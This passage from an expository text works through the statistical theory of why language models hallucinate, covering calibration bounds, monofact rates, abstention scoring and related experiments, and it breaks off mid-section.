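The sum of squares applies to one question at a time, while generative calibration covers a model's whole output. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a document from the training distribution states $y$, and let $g(y)$ be the probability that a document generated by the model does. Different wordings of a statement count as one. Now put all the statements with the same model probability into a group $B$, containing $|B|$ statements. The model is calibrated if

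$$g(y)=\frac{p(B)}{|B|}\quad\text{for every } y \text{ in every group } B.$$

For example, suppose the text contains only three statements, all true, one with probability 0.5 and two with 0.25 each. The model assigns 0.5 to the first statement and 0.125 to each of the other two and to each of two false statements. The model is calibrated because the four statements it assigns 0.125 together make up half of the text and half of its output, yet a quarter of what it generates is false.

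The example also shows how this property differs from confidence calibration. The first statement has a probability of 0.5 because it makes up half of the text, even though it is certainly true. Under confidence calibration, answers with a probability of 0.5 would be right half the time.

Kalai and Vempala measure departures from it by

$$\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)=\frac12\sum_B\sum_{y\in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|}-g(y)\right|,$$

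which lies between 0 and 1. Their main definition puts statements with similar probabilities into a fixed number of groups, each with about the same share of the model's output.

A model that matched the training distribution exactly would have $\mathrm{Mis}=0$, and so would one that generated every plausible statement equally often. If the training text contained only truths, the first model would never generate a falsehood, but the second would almost always generate one. Calibration alone therefore does not determine the error rate, which depends on how much of the training distribution a model can learn from a finite sample.

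### Estimating the facts that training data leave out

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can determine from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If the training data do not mention her lunch, a model cannot work out from them what she ate.

The theorem assumes conditions that favor the model. Training documents are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and each contains at most one fact from the category under study. Every statement in them is true, which rules out errors copied from text, a separate source of falsehoods. The model generates text without a prompt, so misleading questions can't cause its errors.

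The important quantity is the missing mass, the probability that the next document from the training distribution will state a fact that the training data lack. I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once:

$$\widehat{MF}=\frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{n},$$

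where $n$ is the number of documents. Kalai and Vempala call such facts monofacts. Suppose ten documents state fact A four times, fact B three times, and facts C, D and E once each. The estimate is 3/10, so the next document has about a 30% chance of stating something new. The denominator is the number of documents. Of the five distinct facts, 60% appear once, but that is not the monofact rate.

To see why this works, take one of the ten documents away and treat it as a new arrival. Its fact is new to the other nine exactly when the fact appears once in the full set, which is true for three of the ten possible choices. In general, the expected monofact rate in $n$ documents is

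$$\sum_y p(y)\,\bigl(1-p(y)\bigr)^{n-1},$$

which is exactly the expected missing mass after $n-1$ documents. With a large sample, one document makes almost no difference. The error of the estimate shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the distribution.

Many facts can appear only once, even in a collection the size of the web. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers remove duplicates, and that public meeting notes and ordinary posts contain many unremarkable details that nobody repeats. In data that follow a power law, the share of items appearing once often stays constant as the collection grows.

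### The bound

Two further assumptions connect the missing mass to falsehoods. First, false statements must far outnumber true ones, so that $|F|\le e^{-s}|H|$ for some number $s$, where $F$ is the set of true statements and $H$ the set of false ones. Second, the facts must be regular, meaning that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability in the text. The training data therefore do not indicate which unseen statements are true.

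Under these assumptions, any learning algorithm satisfies the following bound with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$g(H)\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

- $g(H)$ is the hallucination rate, the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- $\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate.
- $\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$ is the model's miscalibration. A program that only repeated its training data would generate no falsehoods, but its miscalibration would be at least as large as the missing mass, so it does not violate the bound.
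- $3e^{-s}/\delta$ depends on how rare true statements are. It is negligible when nearly everything plausible is false.
- The square root covers the sampling error of the Good-Turing estimate. At $\delta=0.01$ and a million documents, it is about 0.006.

The proof starts with the total probability that the training distribution gives to unseen facts, which is about $\widehat{MF}$ by the Good-Turing estimate. A calibrated model must give about the same total probability to unseen statements, because the probability in each of its groups has to match the text. Averaging within a group that mixes seen facts with unseen statements could shift some probability onto the seen facts, but there are so few of them by comparison that the shift is small. The model has to divide the remaining probability among the unseen statements without information about which are true. Almost all of them are false,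 so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

Only the middle step uses calibration, as Das and Srivastava (2026) make explicit in *Innovation*. They use "innovation" to mean the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and they prove that it leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Calibration matters because a calibrated model must innovate when the missing mass is large.

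Das and Srivastava also note that the framework has no separate notion of truth. It counts any statement that the document distribution can produce as a fact and any other statement as a hallucination. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that could never appear there would be a hallucination. The theorem is therefore about text, like the other guarantees that follow from log loss.

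### Working the numbers for birthdays

Suppose that 20% of the statements of birthdays in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once. For each person there is one true date and 364 false ones. At 99% probability, the third term of the bound is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones:

$$\frac{300}{364}\approx0.82.$$

Subtracting this from 0.20 gives −0.62, before allowing for miscalibration or sampling error. A hallucination rate cannot be negative, so the bound is uninformative.

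The constant is large because of the method of proof. The proof first shows that a shortfall is at most $2e^{-s}$ on average. It then uses Markov's inequality, a general but crude result about averages, to get a bound that holds with high probability but is 150 times larger. The third term falls to 0.01 when there are 30,000 false statements for every true one. Statements about what someone ate for lunch and where easily exceed that ratio, since a thousand foods and a thousand places make a million combinations for each meal.

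Birthdays also violate strict regularity. If the data give someone's birthday, the other 364 dates for that person are certainly false, while all dates remain possible for an unmentioned person. Kalai and Vempala's relaxed version of the bound covers such cases, but its third term is even larger.

Theorem 2 of Kalai and colleagues handles birthdays much better. It concerns questions, each with one correct answer drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of all the others. The training text gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

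$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\Delta.$$

Here $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and $\Delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, $|E|=364$, so the second term lowers the bound by only 0.005 instead of 0.82. The table gives the bound for a singleton rate of 20%, before subtracting $\Delta$.

| Training examples | Wrong-answer term | Sampling term | Bound |
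|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | None (negative) |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.19 |

$N$ is the number of relevant training examples, here questions about birthdays, not the number of documents in the training data. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem's lower bound reaches 20% only for a calibrated model, in the limit of unlimited examples and very many possible wrong answers. With a million examples, the bound is below 10%.

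The bound can't be improved much for large samples. The second half of the theorem describes an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with

$$\mathrm{err}\;\le\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{\mathrm{sr}}{|E|+1}+\frac{13}{\sqrt N},$$

again with probability at least 99%. (Where questions have different numbers of wrong answers, this half uses the largest number.) At 100 million examples, this limit is 0.20, so the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can guarantee lies between 0.18 and 0.20. Kalai and Vempala have a similar result for generation without questions. Their algorithm memorizes the training facts, generates a random one of them most of the time, and fills a share $\widehat{MF}$ of its output with random unseen statements.

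### How much calibration the newer theorem needs

The measure $\Delta$ is much less demanding than $\mathrm{Mis}$. For birthdays, it compares how often the model and the training text give answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/364. If these make up 85% of the model's answers but only 80% of the answers in the training text, $\Delta$ is 0.05. At 100 million examples, the bound would then fall from 0.18 to 0.13.

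There is a direct reason to expect a small $\Delta$ after pretraining. Multiply the model's probabilities above the threshold by a factor $s$ (a new variable here), rescale everything to sum to one, and call the resulting log loss $L(s)$. Then

$$\Delta=\left|\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1}.$$

If $\Delta$ were large, changing this one factor would lower the loss. This is another case of local loss optimality, and it again assumes that training can find that change.

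An auditor can estimate $\Delta$ by comparing a sample of training text with a sample of generated text. Full generative calibration is much harder to measure, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that doing so may be intractable because each statement has so many possible wordings. The GPT-4 measurements that both papers reproduce come from multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence about either quantity. The assumption that base models are well calibrated about rare facts is plausible, but these measurements do not test it.

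### Repeated facts and facts that follow from rules

If every fact of some kind appears many times in the training data, as Einstein's birthday does, the monofact rate for that kind is close to zero, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for it. The bound applies to each kind of fact separately, so a high monofact rate for facts about people's lunches doesn't force a model to invent books.

The theorem does not explain invented references to books and articles, a well-known kind of hallucination, because most publications appear in several places, such as indexes, authors' CVs and institutional web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles. They conclude that a better architecture or training procedure might remove these errors without post-training.

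The theorem also does not apply to facts that follow from rules. A model may never have seen the statement that 572 is less than 120,523, but it can learn how to compare numbers. It can still get such questions wrong if it represents the task badly. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. Kalai and colleagues suspect that splitting the word into tokens is part of the difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word and counts correctly.

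Many facts fall between these cases. Chemistry does not settle which untried compounds exist, but it makes some far more plausible than others, which violates regularity. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to such cases in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with an intermediate probability of being true. If the frontier statements that a model generates are true with average probability $\gamma$, the expected ratio of true ones to false ones is

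$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.2$, the model makes one discovery for every four false statements. Under the original assumptions, true discoveries would be almost impossible.

Researchers trained two open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties. The training sets were the same size but had different rates of monofacts, which here were combinations of chemical elements that appeared only once. Models trained with more monofacts identified more of the new materials in the test set. The researchers also tested one of the models on unseen materials from the same collection as the training data, and both correct and incorrect new formulas became more common as the monofact rate rose. This agrees with the idea that discoveries and hallucinations come from the same share of the output. However, the error count is probably too high, because a valid material counted as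 wrong if it differed from the recorded one.

### Testing the bound

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experiments on how monofacts, calibration and hallucination are related. Miao and Kearns gave each fact a random number of copies, drawn from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and sampled training data from the enlarged collection. They varied the monofact rate by changing the shape of the Pareto distribution. Because they had built the data distribution, they could calculate miscalibration exactly.

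The first experiments used bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items about a film: an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. A model learned from 10,000 such lists and generated 10,000 of its own. Because its choice of year depended only on the genre, it could easily attach the wrong year to a film. As the monofact rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

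A rate of 50% at the upper end is only half the monofact rate, so for the bound to hold, something else must make up the difference. With 10,000 documents, the sampling term is about 0.06, so miscalibration would have to be at least about 0.44. Miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate. Film facts are also not fully arbitrary, so some of the unseen lists may have been true. Miao and Kearns's results support the direction of the bound, but they did not try to confirm it exactly because the numerical relationship varied with the model and the data.

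The researchers then deliberately introduced miscalibration by giving some training examples extra weight (upweighting), which left the original monofact rate unchanged. In the bigram models, adding one extra count for about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Adding one extra count for every example had no effect, because the relative frequencies stayed the same.

In the second set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned four transformer models (T5-small, T5-large, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large) on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when the rate was lower. In the main test of upweighting, the researchers trained T5-small normally for two-thirds of the run on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%, then repeated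 5% of the examples ten times for the rest.

With upweighting, miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Accuracy on prompted questions, such as someone's date of birth, stayed about the same. Without upweighting, continued training with ordinary log loss slowly improved accuracy, but the hallucination rate remained higher, as the theory predicts.

The effect depended on the type of model. In both GPT-2 models, upweighting late in training made hallucination worse, while upweighting at the start reduced it by 8–10%. In the T5 models, only late upweighting reduced it. Upweighting at both points had little or no effect in any of the four models. Most current language models are decoder-only, like GPT-2, so the 40% reduction is a poor guide to what upweighting would do for them. The experiments were also small and used fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

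Upweighting probably works by making a model generate familiar facts more often and uncertain statements less often. Miao and Kearns warn that upweighting may bias the model toward whichever facts the developers repeat. In the theorem's terms, the model is closer to repeating its training data and gives less probability to unseen statements than a calibrated model would.

The bound allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but doesn't guarantee that it will, and the model with the flattest distribution may be right about rare facts least often. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Differentially private training adds noise to limit the influence of any single example. The researchers fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its original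 training data ended, then had it generate articles on the same topics. An automatic checker found 37.7% of its claims about AI topics correct without privacy protection, and 31.6% correct with the strictest protection they used for fine-tuning.

Private training also flattened the models' next-token distributions, spreading probability over more candidates. The flatter distributions are not necessarily miscalibrated, because a model that has learned less should be less certain. But they show how far a real learner can fall short of the theory's ideal learner, which remembers a fact after seeing it once. In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model learned a fact only after it had appeared several times. For such a model, facts that appear two or three times are effectively unseen too, so the monofact rate understates how many facts it is likely to get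 wrong.

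## Whether a language model could avoid these errors

The "must" in Kalai and Vempala's title holds under two conditions: the facts are arbitrary, so a model can't infer them from the training data, and the model satisfies generative calibration. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues made these conditions easier to examine by relating the generation of true statements to the simpler task of recognizing them.

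### From generating statements to recognizing them

The plausible statements of some kind can be divided into a set $V$ of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set $E$ of errors. The analysis assumes that the training text contains no errors. In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier has to tell the two sets apart. Half of its test statements come from the training distribution, and the other half are drawn uniformly at random from $E$.

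Any language model can serve as this classifier. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. Let $A$ be the set of statements it accepts and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{IIV}}$ the share of test statements it gets wrong. If $p$ is the training distribution and $g$ the model's distribution, Corollary 1 gives a lower bound on the probability that the model generates an error:

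$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{IIV}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\Delta,\qquad \Delta=|g(A)-p(A)|.$$

The classifier can make two kinds of error, and each corresponds to errors in what the model generates. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice the statement's $1/(2|E|)$ share of the test. This is the source of the factor of 2.

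If the classifier rejects valid statements, those statements make up some share of the training text. The model generates rejected statements with a total probability within $\Delta$ of that share. There are at most $|V|$ valid statements among them, each with probability at most $1/|E|$, so very little of the total can fall on valid statements and the rest falls on errors.

For example, suppose the text from which the training data are drawn states ten people's birthdays equally often, but the training data include only eight of them. There are 3,640 possible false statements and 11 valid ones, including "I don't know", which this text never uses. A calibrated model gives each of the eight birthdays it has seen a probability of 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 730 possible birthdays of the other two people. Each of those gets 1/3,650, just under the threshold of 1/3,640.

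The classifier therefore rejects the two true birthdays that were missing from the model's training data. They make up 20% of the text and 10% of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{IIV}}=0.1$. With $\Delta=0$, the bound is $0.2-0.003=0.197$. The model's actual error rate is $0.2\times364/365$, or 0.199.

The same reduction covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give a trigram model two openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with the possible endings "her mind" and "his mind". The model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word, so it treats the two openings alike and produces the wrong ending at least half the time. When a question has exactly one valid response and "I don't know" is not an option, their bound holds without the term $\Delta$, so a model can't avoid it by becoming miscalibrated.

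### Why training reduces the miscalibration term

To derive the link between $\Delta$ and the slope of the log loss, multiply the model's probability for every statement in $A$ by a factor $s$. The probabilities now sum to $1+(s-1)\,g(A)$, and dividing by this total makes them sum to one again. The expected log loss becomes

$$L(s)=L(1)-p(A)\ln s+\ln\bigl(1+(s-1)\,g(A)\bigr).$$

The second term is there because a share $p(A)$ of the text gains the factor $s$, and the third comes from the rescaling. At $s=1$, where nothing changes, the slope is

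$$L'(1)=g(A)-p(A),$$

and its absolute value is $\Delta$. If the model generates statements from $A$ too often, lowering $s$ slightly reduces the loss, and if it generates them too rarely, raising $s$ does.

Training therefore tends to reduce $\Delta$, but doing so may lower the loss only slightly. If $A$ makes up 85% of the model's output but only 80% of the text, the best choice of $s$ lowers the loss by about 0.009 nats per statement, or less than 0.001 nats per token in a ten-token statement. The model must also make this adjustment one token at a time, as with other adjustments to whole answers.

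A small $\Delta$ is a very weak form of calibration because it involves only one threshold. As with generative calibration, even a model that has learned nothing can satisfy it. In the birthday example, a model that gives all 3,651 statements the same probability puts them all below the threshold. $A$ is then empty and $\Delta$ is zero, but 99.7% of what the model generates is false. The theorem is stronger because its bound requires so little calibration.

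### Models that make no errors

Models that never state a falsehood are easy to describe. The table shows how several of them, and two that make errors, handle the ten birthdays.

| Model | Error rate | $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{IIV}}$ | $\Delta$ | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its guesses evenly for the two unseen people | 0.199 | 0.2 | 0 | Accuracy about those two |
| Always guesses January 1 for them (wrongly) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Accuracy about them, and calibration |
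| Always generates "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | 1 | All information |
| Looks up three birthdays, otherwise "I don't know" | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Everything outside its table |
| Repeats its training data | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Every new statement, true or false |
| States the eight birthdays it has seen, otherwise "I don't know" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | An answer about the other two |
| Matches the training distribution exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, but it needs data on all ten |

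Kalai and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it responds to everything else with "I don't know". Few people would want to use it, but it disproves the claim that every language model must hallucinate.

The model in the last row is calibrated and makes no errors. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai, describes another, which generates every valid statement equally often. It is calibrated in the sense of $\Delta$ and never wrong, even if the text states some facts far more often than others. Both models satisfy the bound because they can distinguish every valid statement from every error. Errors are unavoidable for a calibrated model only when it can't do this.

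A model that gives up calibration can still make errors. The model that always answers January 1 is just as miscalibrated as the one that answers "I don't know", but only the second avoids errors. Das and Srivastava's result on innovation also has a converse, which is that in their framework a model that generates nothing outside its training data can't hallucinate. They also show that adding training data alone can't eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds had left open the possibility that it could.

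### Abstaining without misjudging one's reliability

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) present a later version of the theory in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means agreement with the text, so a model can be poorly calibrated in this sense without misjudging how reliable it is. The model that abstains on two of the ten birthdays is one example, because it generates "I don't know" 20% of the time and the phrase never appears in the text.

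That model can still have calibrated confidence. When asked for each person's birthday, it gives eight answers with full confidence, and all are correct. For the other two people, it can still estimate internally that each date has a probability of 1/365, which is how often such a guess would be right. It can say "I don't know" without changing that estimate.

The same is true at intermediate levels of confidence. If a calibrated model stops answering whenever its confidence is below 0.75, the points to the left of 0.75 disappear from its reliability diagram and the others stay where they are. No more than a quarter of its remaining answers will be wrong. Avoiding falsehoods therefore doesn't require poor confidence calibration, and a model that misjudged its own reliability would have more trouble deciding when to abstain. Abstaining does make calibration harder to measure, because samples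 that all read "I don't know" don't show how confident the model was.

A calibrated base model can supply the information needed to decide when to abstain. The *Nature* paper tests a simple method in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. For an unknown birthday, two random guesses agree only once in 365 attempts on average. In the example with ten people, the method would reduce the error rate from 20% to about 0.05%.

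On SimpleQA, the method reduced errors in all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). It also reduced the number of correct answers, because a model's responses sometimes conflict on a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

Pretraining does little to teach a model when to abstain. In the birthday example, the text never continues with "I don't know", so log loss penalizes any probability the model gives that answer. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem, and Kalai and colleagues' bound already allows for them. Such admissions reflect only what the writer didn't know. An obituary writer knows the date of birth, so the text contains a date even when the model can't predict it.

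### Stated confidence targets

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention.

They propose adding a confidence target $t$ to the instructions of existing tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose answer is right with probability $c$, the expected score from answering is

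$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $c>t$. The penalty is 1 point at $t=0.5$, 3 points at $t=0.75$ and 9 points at $t=0.9$. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioral calibration for a model that answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated target and abstains otherwise. Researchers can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets, without having to add up the probabilities of all the ways to phrase an answer.

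The grading rule can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model would score −4. Neither model had instructions about such a penalty, so these scores only illustrate the effect of the rule.

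Horokh and Rizzo put the scoring rule in the prompt in their experiment with four models, and they report that all four then abstained more often. Answering twice raised the models' net scores when the prompt stated the rule but lowered them when it didn't.

### The cost of abstaining

The main practical objection is that abstention discards too many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%. The model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce that rate to 5%. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 71% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would still have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and the share withheld falls below 5% only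 at 0.95 or higher. Published AUROCs for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

Despite this objection, abstention still avoids the errors. How many correct answers are lost by abstaining also depends on the kind of question. An ideal learner either knows a birthday or has no information about it, so it can easily tell the two cases apart and loses almost no correct answers by abstaining. Real models remember many facts partially, and Yona and colleagues cite AUROC values of only 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when it wrote biographies. They conjecture that models may lack the information needed to separate their errors from their knowledge, however developers train them. The published values are consistent with this but can't show that the limit is permanent.

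They suggest that a model should express its uncertainty instead of either answering without qualification or declining to answer. They redefine hallucinations as confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable qualification no longer counts as one. This would preserve many useful answers at intermediate confidence. It helps much less with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because a date offered with 1/365 confidence is not useful.

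Current training can also make abstention worse. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason reduced their performance on abstention by an average of 24%, though across only two pairs of models. The proposed cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, which teaches a model always to give one. If so, the failure comes from the choice of reward and is not mathematically necessary.

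Kalai and colleagues also reply that recognizing a gap in knowledge can be easier than filling it. In their example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Validity and breadth

A separate body of theory concerns how much a generator must leave out to avoid errors. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) considers an algorithm that receives valid strings one at a time from an unknown language, which belongs to a known collection of candidates. The algorithm never sees an invalid string and gets no feedback on its own output. It succeeds if, from some point on, every new string it generates is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this is possible, even though identifying the language is impossible in general.

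For example, suppose the strings are integers. The unknown set contains either all the integers or only those from some limit upward, where the limit is zero or below. An algorithm that generates only positive numbers never makes an error, but it misses every negative number in the set. To cover all the negative numbers, it would have to assume at some stage that there is no limit, and no finite list of examples can confirm that.

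Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, define breadth as eventually being able to generate every unseen valid string. They show that, for many collections of languages, no algorithm can do this and also avoid invalid strings. But Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, give an algorithm with less breadth whose output eventually stays valid and still covers a positive fraction of the language. Positive numbers, for example, make up about half of all whole numbers, counting outward from zero. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) continues this work by studying how much breadth a valid generator can have.

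Like generative calibration, full breadth requires a model to generate statements it has not seen and can't verify. But the results on breadth concern what happens after unlimited examples and give no error rate for a finite training set. The algorithm must also keep generating new strings, so it can't abstain. An assistant can be useful without being able to state every truth, so it doesn't need full breadth.

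### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

The broadest claim comes from computability theory. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answers. They show that language models can't learn every such function, and conclude that a model used as a general problem solver will inevitably hallucinate. Proofs of this kind rely on a diagonal argument, which numbers the models and chooses the true answers so that model 1 gets question 1 wrong, model 2 gets question 2 wrong, and so on, leaving every model on the list wrong at least once.

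The disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is partly about definitions. If any departure from the true answer is a hallucination, then "I don't know" is one too, and a model can't avoid hallucinating by abstaining. If only false statements count, the lookup table with a calculator is a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that they are inevitable "only for base models", and see no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce them to zero. Even for base models, "inevitable" is too strong unless some facts can't be learned from the data.

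A further objection is that the diagonal argument doesn't show how often the errors occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that some errors are unavoidable but deny that this explains the problems people have with language models in practice. A model could be wrong on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks. The bound for facts seen once is more informative here because it gives a rate that depends on the training data.

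*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) applies computability theory to models that are allowed to abstain. Such a model can avoid hallucination completely, but for some problems the set of questions it is guaranteed to answer correctly may have to be very small. The theoretical limit is then on how many questions the model can answer, which resembles the trade-off Yona and colleagues describe for real models.

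## When frequency in text matches truth and when it does not

The theory of hallucination assumes training text without errors, so it covers falsehoods that come from missing facts. Real text also contains repeated mistakes, and a model that has learned the text well will reproduce them. So the fourth step of the argument from log loss to truth, which assumes that proportions in text match the truth, can fail even for a model that predicts text perfectly.

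The step needs a precise condition. For each question, take the relevant text, meaning text that could follow the same prompt, and call the answer that appears there most often the leading answer. The condition is

$$P(\text{leading answer is true}\mid \text{its share of the text}=v)=v\quad\text{for every } v.$$

Among questions whose leading answer has a 70% share, for example, that answer must be true 70% of the time. If a model has learned the shares exactly, its confidence in each leading answer equals that answer's share, so it has confidence calibration about truth exactly when this condition holds. A less accurate model that is calibrated with respect to the text needs its own answers, at each level of confidence, to be true as often as they agree with the text.

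Log loss can't guarantee either condition, because it depends only on the model's probabilities and the tokens that came next. If the text stayed the same but different answers were true, every model would have the same loss, so the same model would still be the best, but its calibration about truth could go from perfect to terrible.

### One hundred questions at 60%

Suppose a model has perfectly learned the relevant text for 100 questions. For each question, the most common answer makes up 60% of the answers in the text, and four other answers make up 10% each. On some questions, the most common answer is true because most writers know it and the rest make unrelated mistakes. On others, it is false because most writers share a misconception, and one of the 10% answers is true.

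| Questions | Confidence | True leading answers | Calibration about truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with scattered errors | 0.6 | 100 | Underconfident by 40 points |
| 100 with a leading misconception | 0.6 | 0 | Overconfident by 60 points |
| 60 with scattered errors, 40 with a misconception | 0.6 | 60 | Perfect |

The model's expected log loss is 1.23 nats per question in all three rows, and no model could do better on this text.

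The mixture in the last row also passes a stricter test. The model gives each of the 400 less common answers a probability of 0.1, and 40 of them are true. Its probabilities are therefore right at both levels, but its confidence is badly wrong on every question, too low on 60 and too high on 40.

In the earlier example of a model that was underconfident in history and overconfident in chemistry, a correction that took the question into account would have lowered the loss, so we could expect training to find it. But here, 40% of the text gives other answers to the questions with scattered errors. Raising the model's confidence on those questions would increase the loss, so more training on the same text won't help.

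Nothing ensures that the two kinds of question occur in a ratio of 60 to 40. For the condition to hold generally, the ratio would also have to change with the leading answer's share. Where that share is 90%, nine leading answers would have to be true for every one that is a misconception.

### Why ordinary benchmarks meet the condition

The good results on trivia and word problems don't require such a coincidence. The five sample questions and answers in each prompt made it look like a quiz or an exercise book, and someone has usually checked the answers in such text. If all the written answers are true, agreeing with the text is the same as agreeing with the truth, so the condition holds at every level of confidence.

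A quiz book gives only one answer to each question, so that answer has a 100% share. If a model assigns it a probability of only 0.7, the missing 0.3 reflects what the model has failed to learn, not disagreement among writers.

A benchmark's answer key is the same kind of text that the model was trained on. A reliability diagram for quiz questions therefore measures how well the model predicts the key's answers, and people connect those answers to the truth by checking them. If the training text and the key contain the same mistake, the diagram will not reveal it.

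Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory strictly applies only when a model is tested on the same distribution it was trained on. A test of grade-school word problems doesn't meet this condition, because no developer pretrains a model only on such problems. But the researchers suggest that pretraining data are so large and varied that a model can behave as if it had trained on each test's distribution, as long as the questions and the style of prompt are reasonably familiar.

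A model that can distinguish trivia from word problems can be calibrated on both, and the same is true of reliable and unreliable sources. If the model can recognize a quiz, the relevant frequency is how often each answer appears in quizzes, not how often people get the answer wrong elsewhere on the web.

### The same question in different contexts

A model with low log loss has to continue different kinds of text differently. In a geography textbook, a sentence about Australia's capital should almost always continue with "Canberra". In a forum thread full of mistakes, "Sydney" deserves more probability, and in a novel the capital might be a city that doesn't exist. If $c$ is the context, $s$ the kind of source and $y$ the answer, then

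$$p(y\mid c)=\sum_s p(s\mid c)\,p(y\mid s,c).$$

The first factor is the probability that the text comes from a particular kind of source, and the second is the probability that such a source would give the answer $y$. The text's wording and layout and the accuracy of its earlier statements are evidence about the source.

Suppose half of all passages come from careful writers, who get 95% of their facts right, and half from careless writers, who get 40% right. The table shows how one earlier statement changes the probability that the next one is true.

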